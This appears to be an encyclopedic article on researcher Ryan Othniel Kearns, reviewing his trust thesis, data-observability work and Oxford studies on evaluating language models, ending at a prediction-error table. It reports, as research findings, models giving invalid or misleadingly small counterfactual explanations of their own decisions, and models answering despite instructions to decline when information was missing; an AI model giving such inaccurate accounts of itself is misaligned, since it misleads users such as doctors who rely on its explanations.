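# Ryan Othniel Kearns: education, industry work and research on AI evaluation at Oxford

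## Before Oxford: philosophy, computer science and data monitoring

Ryan Othniel Kearns is a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute who studies how to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He studied computer science and philosophy at Stanford University and worked as a data scientist at the software company Monte Carlo before moving to the University of Oxford. AI evaluation means systematically testing what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The most common test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models.

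A driving test shows why this is hard. The licensing office wants to know whether a candidate is a safe driver, but nobody can observe that directly, so the office has to infer it from the faults an examiner marks on a set route. A quality that has to be inferred in this way is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. A test whose route has no one-way streets may have little construct validity, however carefully the examiner marks. A candidate could also rehearse the exact route for a month and pass without being able to drive anywhere else. The equivalent in AI is contamination, where the test questions were already in the model's training data, which can raise its score.

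Construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted tests for things such as personality that they couldn't verify directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, splits it into several checks. Content validity is whether the tasks include every important part of the ability, and predictive validity is whether the score forecasts later performance, as a driving test should forecast crashes. Both are harder to apply to an ability like reasoning, because people disagree about what its parts are. Researchers can easily mark a model's answers to a thousand logic puzzles and still disagree about whether the marks are a sign of intelligence.

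### A thesis on trust

Kearns earned a BS in Computer Science and a BA with honours in Philosophy at Stanford, both with distinction according to HAI Lab, an Oxford philosophy and AI group he belongs to. His paper on trust is also his honours thesis, identified on the title page as his honours essay for the philosophy department and dated 9 May 2022. The online version followed in 2023.

*Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2023) opens with a story about lending a car to an English friend. The friend had earned his American licence in a quiet suburb near the university, and Kearns let him drive alone. The friend then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Afterwards Kearns still trusted him to drive around the neighbourhood, but not in the city.

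Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation between three things: A trusts B to do X. Kearns objects that such a relation must either hold or not hold for any given A, B and X, but "I trust my friend to drive my car" is neither true nor false until someone specifies where. He adds a fourth term, so that A trusts B to do X in context C. To keep the context from including everything, he limits it to facts about A and to A's beliefs about B, about X, and about how well B has done X in other circumstances. It excludes facts about B that A doesn't know, because they may affect whether B succeeds but not whether A trusts B.

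His own account of trust has two conditions. For A to trust B to do X in context C, A must take an unquestioning attitude to whether B will do X, and must be counting on X as a means to one of A's own ends. The first condition comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose example is a climber who does not keep wondering about the rope. Kearns thinks this condition is too broad by itself. For example, a despot's aide might be certain that the despot will invade a neighbouring country and be too frightened to question it. The aide has the unquestioning attitude but dreads the invasion, and it would be odd to call that trust.

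Neither condition mentions goodwill, which Annette Baier made central to trust in a 1986 essay that most later writers on the subject cite. Kearns gives two reasons for leaving it out. The first is that trust can disappear while goodwill stays the same. If you trust someone to carry an ornate tea kettle into the dining room and a pack of small cousins starts racing around at knee height, you reasonably stop trusting them to do it, though neither their goodwill nor the action has changed. The second reason concerns machines. A driver at a junction who relies on the indicator of an oncoming Tesla with a tinted windscreen behaves the same way whether a person or the autopilot is steering. Kearns sees no reason why the driver's trust should count as something less if the seat turns out to be empty.

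An opponent can object that the fourth place, for context, is unnecessary because "driving in the city" and "driving in the suburbs" are different actions. Kearns replies that contextual factors are facts about the truster, and that no English speaker would include A's beliefs in a description of what B does. This is a fair answer for beliefs about B's character, but it is weaker for his opening example, because city streets fit naturally into a description of the driving. There he falls back on the claim that a separate context is at least more compact and manageable. He also grants that a reader can accept the half of his thesis about context and still believe in goodwill.

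The last part applies this to explainable AI, whose researchers build tools to show people how an opaque model reached its output. They often name user trust as their goal but work on explanation instead, because trust is hard to quantify. Kearns argues that explanation is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. A mechanic who says he started the car by hitting the bonnet with a wrench may be explaining accurately what he did, but his explanation is a good reason not to hire him. Soldiers trust orders that come without explanation. On the contextual account, an explanation works indirectly by changing the user's beliefs, which may move the user from a context without trust into one with it. Information about a model's algorithm or code changes beliefs about the model, while records of particular runs change beliefs about the task and the model's past performance.

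His worked example is a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A technique called integrated gradients compares each photograph with a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, and scores how much each pixel raised or lowered the prediction. The high-scoring patches tend to be lesions, which an eye doctor can inspect to judge whether the network is using the right signs. Kearns says he could probably not tell a lesion from dust on the lens, and would instead rely on how often specialists had agreed with the network. The same explanation can therefore convince one user but not another, so researchers have to assess it separately for each kind of user.

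The thesis is about when people trust. Kearns counts an explanation as successful if trust follows, so a fluent but false explanation would pass. He hopes that trust is more appropriate in the new context, but his two conditions don't separate deserved trust from undeserved trust. In his account, evidence of how well a system performs matters only once it has changed what the user believes.

### Turning conversation into commands

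Earlier, Kearns was a research intern at Stanford's Open Virtual Assistant Lab, where he worked on semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary language into commands a computer can run. In *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Campagna, Semnani and colleagues (2020) tried to do this for whole conversations. Kearns is the third of the paper's six authors. A Wizard-of-Oz dialogue is a conversation between two people, one of whom plays the automatic assistant. In MultiWOZ, a well-known collection of these dialogues, the speakers arrange restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and sightseeing.

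Earlier systems recorded what the user wanted as a list of slots and values, such as "food: Indian". Such a list can't express "or" or "not", and it leaves out what the assistant has said. Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant and then asks about Indian food. If the assistant has just reported plenty of cheap places, the user wants one that is also Indian. If it has found none, the user has probably dropped the price requirement. Campagna and colleagues extended ThingTalk, a programming language from their earlier work, to record the whole state of the conversation, including the assistant's replies and the search results.

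Labelling training examples by hand is expensive, and the labels are often wrong, so they also wrote a simulator that produced about a million artificial conversations. They reworded these automatically and used them to train a language model with roughly 400 million parameters. They then trained it on 168 real conversations they had labelled themselves, about 2% of the usual number. Finally, the model labelled more real conversations and learned from its own labels.

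The finished parser got 79.2% of the user's turns exactly right when it was given the correct history. The figure fell to 44.1% when it also had to get every earlier turn right, which is closer to real use. With the 168 hand-labelled conversations alone, the scores were 73.7% and 35.7%, so a small amount of careful labelling accounted for most of the accuracy. In the validation data, the parser handled only 16.7% of turns in which the user asked about two subjects at once, a kind of turn the simulator never produced.

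Kearns and his co-authors first had to repair the benchmark. They relabelled the entire MultiWOZ test set, and their slot values differed from the existing ones in 83% of turns. The new labels also follow different conventions, so that figure is not an error rate, but they did find plain mistakes and inconsistencies in the old labels. A system could therefore lose marks on the old test for a correct answer. The parser dates from the years just before general-purpose chatbots, when researchers still built assistants one subject at a time.

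### Monte Carlo and data observability

The pandemic moved the lab's work online in 2020. Kearns said in a podcast interview, *How Observability is Advancing Data Reliability and Data Quality* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2022), that the research did not suit remote working and that he wanted a break from university. He emailed mentors at GGV Capital, a venture capital firm where he had interned, and they introduced him to Monte Carlo, which they had just invested in. In *4 Reasons Why I Joined Monte Carlo's Data Science Team*, Kearns (2021) recalls that the company had 15 people and had not launched a product, and that he planned to stay for nine months. He started in September 2020 as an intern and the team's third data scientist. In May 2022 he was still there, as a founding data scientist, while he finished his degrees.

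The 2021 post appeared on his employer's blog and invites readers to apply for jobs, which makes its praise for the product less credible. Kearns also argued in the post that unrepresentative and misunderstood datasets are the main causes of algorithmic bias in areas such as facial recognition and hiring. He was concerned there with the data that goes into AI systems rather than the tests people run on them.

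Monte Carlo sells data observability, an organisation's ability to tell whether its data is healthy. A large company copies data from many sources through a chain of programs, known as a pipeline, into tables that feed reports and other software. Any program in the chain can fail unnoticed. Kearns and his colleagues sorted the warning signs under five headings: whether the data is up to date (freshness), whether its values look normal (distribution), whether the expected amount has arrived (volume), whether the table's structure has changed (schema), and which tables depend on which others (lineage). Kearns first built the models for distribution.

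In *Data Observability in Practice*, a tutorial from March 2021, Kearns works through a freshness alert on an invented table of planets. About 100 new rows normally arrive each day, but there are six gaps of more than a day, lasting 8, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3 days. Kearns stipulates that both 8-day gaps, the 5-day gap and one of the 3-day gaps are genuine faults, and that the other two are harmless, as when a telescope is down for maintenance. The detector's only rule is to raise an alert for any gap longer than a chosen number of days.

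The rule's precision is the share of its alerts that point to a real fault, and its recall is the share of real faults that set off an alert. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Kearns calculates the results for thresholds of three and five days; the other two rows follow from the same six gaps.

| Alert if the gap exceeds | Real faults caught | False alarms | Faults missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
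|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 days | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 days | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 5 days | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The four-day rule scores best only because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. If a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, the team can use a version of the score that treats recall as twice as important, and the two-day rule then scores best despite its false alarms. The team has to judge which score to use. Kearns chose the labels arbitrarily for the exercise, and he warns readers that they cannot calculate a detector's accuracy without some ground truth, a record of which alerts were right.

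Real customers have too many tables for anyone to set such thresholds by hand. Kearns told Deighan and Diesinger that fixed rules, such as a promise that a dashboard will never show data more than six hours old, suit perhaps 1% of the tables in a modern company. For the rest, Monte Carlo used about a dozen machine-learning models that learn what is normal for each table and flag anything unusual. In one case, the share of unique values in a column dropped from about 99% to about 50% in a single step because a faulty job had duplicated the whole table. Lior Gavish, the company's co-founder, added that the customer used its data for billing and might have charged people twice. Kearns said these models cover around 80% of what a customer needs, which is a vendor's own estimate.

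After an alert, someone still has to find the cause. In *Data Observability*, an earlier instalment of the same series, Kearns gives an example in which the average score for planets' habitability falls by half. The share of zeros in that column had jumped from none to 37% on 19 July 2020, the same day two new columns appeared in the table that supplies its data. With a map of which tables depend on which, an engineer can go straight to the new columns.

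The tutorials grew out of a live course that Kearns taught with Barr Moses, Monte Carlo's chief executive, for the technical publisher O'Reilly. In September 2022, O'Reilly published *Data Quality Fundamentals* in collaboration with Monte Carlo, with Moses, Gavish and Vorwerck credited on the cover. Kearns states on his website that he wrote three of its chapters. In the acknowledgements, Moses and colleagues thank him as a contributor "whose name could have been on the byline" and credit him with "spearheading several chapters", which fits his account, though they do not say how many or which ones. The fourth chapter, on detecting anomalies, uses the same kind of invented planet data as his tutorials and repeats some of their headings.

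After Monte Carlo, Kearns went to London as a Founder in Residence at Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs people before they have a company. In a World Economic Forum profile, its co-founder Matt Clifford describes the method as six months of intensive work in which recruits form a team and test an idea.

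## First studies of language models at Oxford, 2024 to 2025

Kearns came to AI evaluation at Oxford through philosophy and social data science. The philosopher Philipp Koralus founded the Laboratory for Human-Centered AI (HAI Lab) in 2024 to turn philosophical theories into open-source code, on the view that researchers cannot judge some ideas about AI without running experiments. Kearns became a research associate there. The Cosmos Institute, which funds members of the lab, supported him with a Cosmos Fellowship during two of his three early studies of language models.

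He also took the MSc in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), where Adam Mahdi supervised his prize-winning thesis on AI evaluation. In OII's *Introducing the 2025 MSc Thesis Prize Winners* (2026), Kearns thanks "Jonathan and Andrew for introducing me to this literature", without giving their surnames. Andrew is probably Andrew Bean, because he co-wrote two of the three studies and is the first author of *Measuring what Matters*, which is about the same subject as the thesis. He could also be Andrew Keenan Richardson, the first author of the HAI Lab study.

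### Predicting how a model will go wrong

According to Koralus's erotetic theory of reason, people reason by answering questions ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). When they hear that one of two things is true, they take it as a question about which one. They then treat the next thing they hear as the answer, even if it doesn't settle the question.

Suppose some people are playing cards. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In unpublished data that Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) cite in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, 60% of people said yes. The correct answer is no, because John could have a queen, Peter a jack and Sally a king without Mary having an ace.

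According to the theory, people hear the first statement as "Are we in the ace-and-king situation or the queen-and-jack situation?" Sally's king matches the ace-and-king situation, so they discard the other and conclude that Mary has her ace. They could have caught the mistake by asking whether John might still have the queen. Koralus calls a judgment that survives all such questions an erotetic equilibrium, and there are mathematical proofs that reasoners who reach it meet the standards of classical logic. The same process therefore explains both good reasoning and predictable mistakes.

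Koralus and Vincent Wang-Maścianica had already tested the theory on OpenAI's GPT models in *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), and it predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Richardson, Kearns and their three co-authors tested whether this held across many companies' models. They started with textbook patterns of inference, altered them at random with a program, and kept 383 problems for which the theory predicts a particular wrong conclusion. They then put each problem into an unfamiliar story. In one, an alchemist has learned that either cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or the two substances have a different pair of properties. They asked the models what followed from the premises and warned them that nothing might. GPT-4.1 mini translated the models' replies into formal notation without seeing the premises, and a logic program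 checked whether each conclusion followed.

The 38 models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Richardson and colleagues measured each model's strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. On average the models were right 40.6% of the time, and stronger models did no better than weaker ones. However, a larger share of the stronger models' mistakes were the ones the theory predicts. The rank correlation between a model's rating and this share was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings match exactly. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.027), but it leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

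The researchers found no significant trend in total human-like errors as models got stronger, though the study's original title might suggest an increase. When Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026) published the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they renamed it *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They now describe the result as a change in the mix of errors, and say that it does not by itself imply that people and models share an internal process.

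They also reversed the order of the premises, which doesn't affect the logic but often affects people's answers. In the card problem, Sally's king would then come before any alternatives it could eliminate. Reversal turned 68% of GPT-4.5's predicted mistakes into correct answers, and 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. This is better evidence for the theory than the correlation is, because it shows that changing the problem changes the answers.

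The main limitation is that an error counts as "human-like" if the theory predicts it, without a comparison to people who answered the same 383 problems. The scoring rule is also generous, since any conclusion that follows from the premises counts as correct. A model could therefore pass by repeating a premise, which makes the flat accuracy hard to interpret. The 2026 version covers the same 38 models, the newest from early 2025, so the trend may not hold for later ones. HAI Lab's *Humans In Humans Out* project page links to the lab's open-source problem generator, which anyone can use to make new problems and test them.

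### Respelling a language puzzle

Mahdi's group at the OII used linguistics puzzles, rather than invented alchemy, to keep models from relying on what they had already read. In a linguistics olympiad, school students get a few sentences in a language they have probably never seen, with translations, and have to work out its rules. Bean, Hellsten and colleagues (2024) had turned such puzzles into a benchmark in *LINGOLY*, choosing mostly languages with little written material to limit contamination. But a model may still know something about a rare language, in which case a correct answer is poor evidence of reasoning. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage by changing the spelling.

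One of their puzzles uses the Turkish ending that means "-less". Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it. The ending is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı* (an *i* without a dot). Shuffling the letters freely would destroy this pattern and might make the puzzle impossible to solve, so Khouja and colleagues let the four vowel pairs swap with one another but never split a pair. The respelling below is an invented example that follows this rule.

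| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| house, homeless | ev, evsiz | os, ostuv |
| salt, saltless | tuz, tuzsuz | zıv, zıvtıv |
| word, wordless | söz, sözsüz | tev, tevtiv |
| taste, tasteless | tat, tatsız | zöz, zöztüv |

A solver who is told that *oz* means "meat" and sees that *os* becomes *ostuv* can work out that "meatless" is *oztuv*. The same steps lead from *et* to *etsiz* in real Turkish. Neither a Turkish speaker nor a model trained on millions of Turkish web pages has an advantage.

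Specialists wrote a separate set of respelling rules for each of 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. The benchmark includes up to six respellings of each puzzle, for a total of 6,995 small questions, and gives credit only for exact answers. The researchers tested fifteen models or settings, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. The best score was about 0.59 on the original spelling and 0.48, by GPT-5, on the respelled puzzles. When each question was scored by the model's worst result across all versions, GPT-5 scored 0.29.

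The models' knowledge of the languages probably explains part of this drop. To see how much models could do without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling, partly by translating straight into Welsh, but only 2% after respelling. The drop was also especially large for well-documented languages such as Japanese, Finnish and Italian. It remained on five puzzles from 2025 that the olympiad had not yet put online, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers.

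Respelled words also look odd, which could make a puzzle harder for anyone. In a trial with 172 people and six fairly easy puzzles, scores were 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions. On the same puzzles, the average model's score dropped by 8.6 points, but models trained to reason at length dropped by only 5.8, almost the same as people. The drop therefore doesn't prove that those models used a shortcut, at least on easy puzzles.

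Another possible cause is the way language models split text into chunks before processing it, since unfamiliar spellings may split badly. Khouja and colleagues tried other ways of splitting the text and saw no improvement. However, their main check used Aya 23 35B, a model that scored under 9% even on the original puzzles, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

Kearns is the seventh of nine authors on the study by Khouja and colleagues. He is not one of its four equal first authors or two equal last authors, so it is weaker evidence of his own ideas than the other two studies.

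Newer models have since taken similar tests, though not this one. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published, so the models could not have seen them. The olympiad's jury marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have come fourth among the human contestants.

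Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and background details from the problems. On the automatic score, Opus 4.8 fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 55.8 to 50.2, drops small enough that they could be due to chance. Removing this information is a milder change than respelling because the words stay recognisable. Given four candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the real word from a problem's language 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

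In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted single examples from 53 UK olympiad puzzles. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, the word for "is" appears in only one example, and two questions depend on it. Three frontier models were instructed to decline to answer when they lacked information, but they rarely did, and they often gave the right answer anyway. Majmudar and Filatova don't conclude that the models remembered the puzzles, since a solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from related forms. Still, a high score on a published puzzle in its original spelling remains hard to interpret, a problem LingOly-TOO was meant to address.

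### Asking a model what would change its mind

In his Stanford thesis, Kearns had asked whether explanations lead people to trust a system. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' explanations of themselves are accurate. Kearns is the second of seven authors.

They give the example of a doctor who consults a language model about a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. The model predicts a high risk of heart disease, and the doctor asks what would have to be different for it to predict a low risk. The model answers that it would have predicted a low risk if the pressure had been 110. This answer is a self-generated counterfactual explanation, in which a model explains its prediction by describing a changed case where it would have predicted something else.

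Anyone can check the claim by opening a new conversation and giving the model the same patient with a pressure of 110. If the prediction changes, the explanation is valid. But if the model would already have changed its prediction at 128, an explanation that gives 110 is unhelpful, because it makes the patient's target look much further away than it is. A good explanation is also minimal: it changes the case no more than necessary. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had found that models often made predictions inconsistent with their own counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues also asked whether the changes were larger than necessary.

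To find the smallest change to a case that changes a model's answer, a researcher has to know the model's answer to every possible case. Mayne and colleagues made this feasible by using three small artificial datasets. In one, the model guesses from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and there are only 1,920 combinations. The other two concern house prices and heart disease, with four features each. The researchers asked each model about every combination to map exactly where its answer changes. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o3.

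When asked only for a counterfactual, the models made large, safe changes. On average, 97% of their explanations on the income data were valid, but across all three datasets they found the smallest working change only 2.9% of the time. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. That answer is valid but gives the user almost no information about the point at which o3's prediction would change.

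The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work and told the models how they would measure it. This time the models suggested changes that were too small. Validity on the income data fell to 36%, meaning that in most cases the change a model said would alter its answer did not. Across the datasets, the models found the exact smallest change more often, but still only 14.9% of the time. For a doctor, a suggested change that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large, because a modest, specific target sounds more credible than an extreme one.

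Poor arithmetic does not explain the stronger models' errors. Given four alternatives, o3 picked the one closest to the original case in all 1,000 trials. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model compared distances correctly, but it wrote as if another model were making the prediction and never tried to predict its own answer for the changed case. Instructing it to do so raised validity on the house data only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models do not learn to do this because ordinary training never rewards them for predicting their own behaviour in a separate conversation.

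The datasets are much simpler than a real patient's record. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The newest models they tested were o3 and GPT-4.1, both from April 2025. More reasoning did not help the models they tested, and they leave open whether training aimed at self-prediction would help.

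## The master's thesis: estimating capabilities from benchmark scores

In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), Kearns turned from testing one ability at a time to combining the results of many benchmarks. He argues that any single mathematics benchmark may suffer from contamination, wrong answer keys or odd phrasing, but that with the right statistics, the separate faults of many such benchmarks should partly cancel out. The problem also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" and lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding that.

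Kearns put the thesis online in February 2026, the same month that OII announced its prize. In the announcement, Mahdi said that Kearns "lays the foundations" for a framework that looks past headline scores to the capabilities behind them. The word "foundations" is about right, since the thesis contains a promising statistical model and two experiments, but the results are more mixed than its conclusion suggests.

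### When two tests measure the same thing

Kearns relies on two checks that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described in 1955. One is convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability agree with each other. For example, MATH is a benchmark of school competition problems, and FrontierMath is a set of unpublished research-level problems. If both measure mathematical ability, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other.

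Tests of one construct should also agree with each other more than they agree with tests of something else, a property called discriminant validity. If scores on MATH agreed as closely with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on another mathematics test, a researcher could conclude only that some models are better at benchmarks in general.

This second check is hard for AI benchmarks to pass, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on 12 tests. The correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50.

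### Two ways to estimate a capability

Psychologists handle this with a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few unobserved factors plus error. Kearns writes it as:

B = LF + E

B is a table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each AI model. F contains each AI model's level on the hidden factors, which stand for capabilities. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. E is everything left over, such as the effect of a confusing instruction in one benchmark.

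Suppose an AI model is 1 unit above average in reasoning and 0.5 above average in knowledge, and a mathematics test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on those factors. The model's expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 units above average. If the model scores 0.7, the 0.2 difference goes into E. Two mathematics tests show convergent validity if both load on the same factor, and discriminant validity if the geography quiz loads less on that factor.

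In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied such a model to 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Ilić and Gignac had a larger sample and a stronger hypothesis, that AI models would show four of the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Their four-ability model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on one general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

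Kearns suspected that the factors found in these studies partly reflected model size, which is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, that a model learns in training. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with size. Developers choose a model's size, and anyone can look it up if they publish it, so recovering it is of little use in a method meant to uncover a hidden capability.

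Computer scientists had instead started with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data or training compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted a scaling law that would work across many developers' models. They applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores for 77 models. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. They used the components to predict performance on harder tasks from the results of weaker models, including GPT-4's performance as an agent.

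Kearns objects that this method does not account for measurement error, which in his notation amounts to setting E to zero. The discarded components do leave a remainder, but the method doesn't separate what is peculiar to one benchmark from what the benchmarks share. If a benchmark has a strange answer format that lowers some models' scores, the component scores include that effect as if it were part of a capability.

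### Adding size to the factor model

Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error term and brings in size:

B' = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the parameter count and w is how strongly size affects each capability. Kearns explains that each capability also has its own residual error, so two AI models with 7 billion parameters can still differ. The equation doesn't show this error, so read literally it gives models of the same size identical capabilities. Size influences capabilities with some error, and capabilities produce benchmark scores with further error.

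B' is the table of scores after a transformation. Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, because they stop at 100%, and on multiple-choice questions even a hopeless model gets some right by guessing. Kearns therefore borrows an S-shaped curve from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that relates a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. With size in place of ability, it is:

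expected score = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp[−α(log n − β)])

The guessing rate c is 0.2 when there are five answer options. The task's difficulty is β, and α sets how steeply scores rise. If a model's log size equals the difficulty, the exponential term is exp(0) = 1, so the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. Much smaller models score close to 0.2 and much larger ones close to 1.

In the full model, the capabilities take the place of log n in this curve. Kearns's software could fit only straight lines, so he bent the scores instead, by running the curve backwards:

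B' = β + (1/α) × log[(B − c) ÷ (1 − B)]

A score of 0.6 gives log(0.4 ÷ 0.4) = 0, so the result is β. With α set to 1, a score of 0.9 gives a result 1.95 above β, and a score of 0.3 gives one 1.95 below it. The formula stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts about three times as much as going from 0.60 to 0.65.

The method is rough in places. The curve describes a single question, and Kearns applies it to a task's average score by assuming that all the questions in the task are equally hard. But he built two of his tasks by pooling three levels of complexity. Both include puzzles with three possible answers, but he lists seven options for each task, which makes the guessing rate too low for the easier puzzles. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question,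 which would let other researchers check this kind of assumption. The transformation is also undefined for scores at or below the guessing rate, which weak models can easily get on a task with two options. Kearns doesn't explain how he handled those scores.

He calls his model the first to extract interpretable and generalisable capabilities from a large collection of benchmark results. That is a little generous, because *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) had already modelled 12 benchmarks with a few hidden skills. Those skills depend on a model's size, the amount of training text, and how efficiently its family of models turns those into skill. Like Kearns's model, *Sloth* uses loadings, an S-shaped curve and a guessing rate. In *Sloth*, though, size, training text and family determine each skill entirely, without error. Kearns adds measurement error and leaves out training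 text and family.

### What happened to the general factor

Kearns took his test results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public website that ran the same tests on thousands of open models. He used one of its six benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, whose creators had picked tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. In one task the model must spot the sarcastic sentence, and in another it must name the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce. After dropping models with missing results, he had data for 4,395 models on 19 of these tasks.

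His first experiment compared five-factor models with and without the two changes, the transformation and the size term. The table leaves out the model with the size term but no transformation. RMSEA measures how badly a statistical model reproduces the correlations in the data, so lower is better. R² is the share of a factor's variation that size accounts for.

| Factor model | Shared variance explained by the largest factors | R² of those factors with size | RMSEA |
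|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 | 0.088 |
| Transformed scores | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores and size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 | 0.068 |

The plain model has one dominant factor, much as in the earlier studies, but the structured capabilities model in the bottom row doesn't. Kearns concludes that this factor was a proxy for size and disappears once the model accounts for size separately. But the factor is already absent in the middle row, where the model has no information about size, so the transformation seems to be what removes it.

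Other figures in the thesis also weigh against Kearns's dismissal of the general factor as "illusory". Model size accounts for less than half of the factor's variation, and one of the new factors follows size more closely than the general factor did. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every subtask in a preliminary check, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest dimension of the data shrank by only about a fifth. AI models evidently differ in something general besides size, perhaps in how well or how long their developers trained them.

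The percentages also need some caution. In this kind of analysis, a researcher can re-express the same factors in different ways without changing the fit, so an even split between two factors depends partly on how the researcher chooses to express them. Maia Polo and colleagues discuss this problem for the skills they estimate.

Adding size improves two standard measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both fall as a statistical model makes the data more probable and rise with each extra quantity it has to estimate, so lower is better. With transformed scores, adding size lowered the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743 and the BIC from 222,703 to 219,439, even though it meant estimating five more quantities. However, all the absolute fit measures, including RMSEA, got slightly worse. Part of the reason may be that the larger model must also reproduce every subtask's correlation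 with size. As most people would expect, knowing an AI model's size helps to predict its scores, but the five capabilities don't fully capture how. Kearns says in his conclusion that his model wins on both fit and parsimony. It fits better than the plain factor model but worse than the one with transformed scores alone.

Kearns's description of the new factors is better supported. The first rises earliest with model size and loads on counting, reading tables and working out dates. The second appears in larger models and loads on sarcasm, humorous misspellings and judgments about cause. The third appears mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks with many steps, such as tracking who holds which ball after several swaps. This account of what improves as models grow is plausible and more useful than a single score, but it is still an interpretation, which Kearns reached by reading the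 task descriptions after the analysis.

### Predicting a task the model has not seen

The second experiment tested Kearns's method against observational scaling laws. He held out one subtask and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to estimate how much each capability mattered for it, and predicted the top 20%. He repeated this for all 19 subtasks. The last column below excludes the Temporal sequences subtask, in which the model works out from a list of sightings when someone was free to visit a place such as a museum.

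| Method | Average test error | Average without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.354 |

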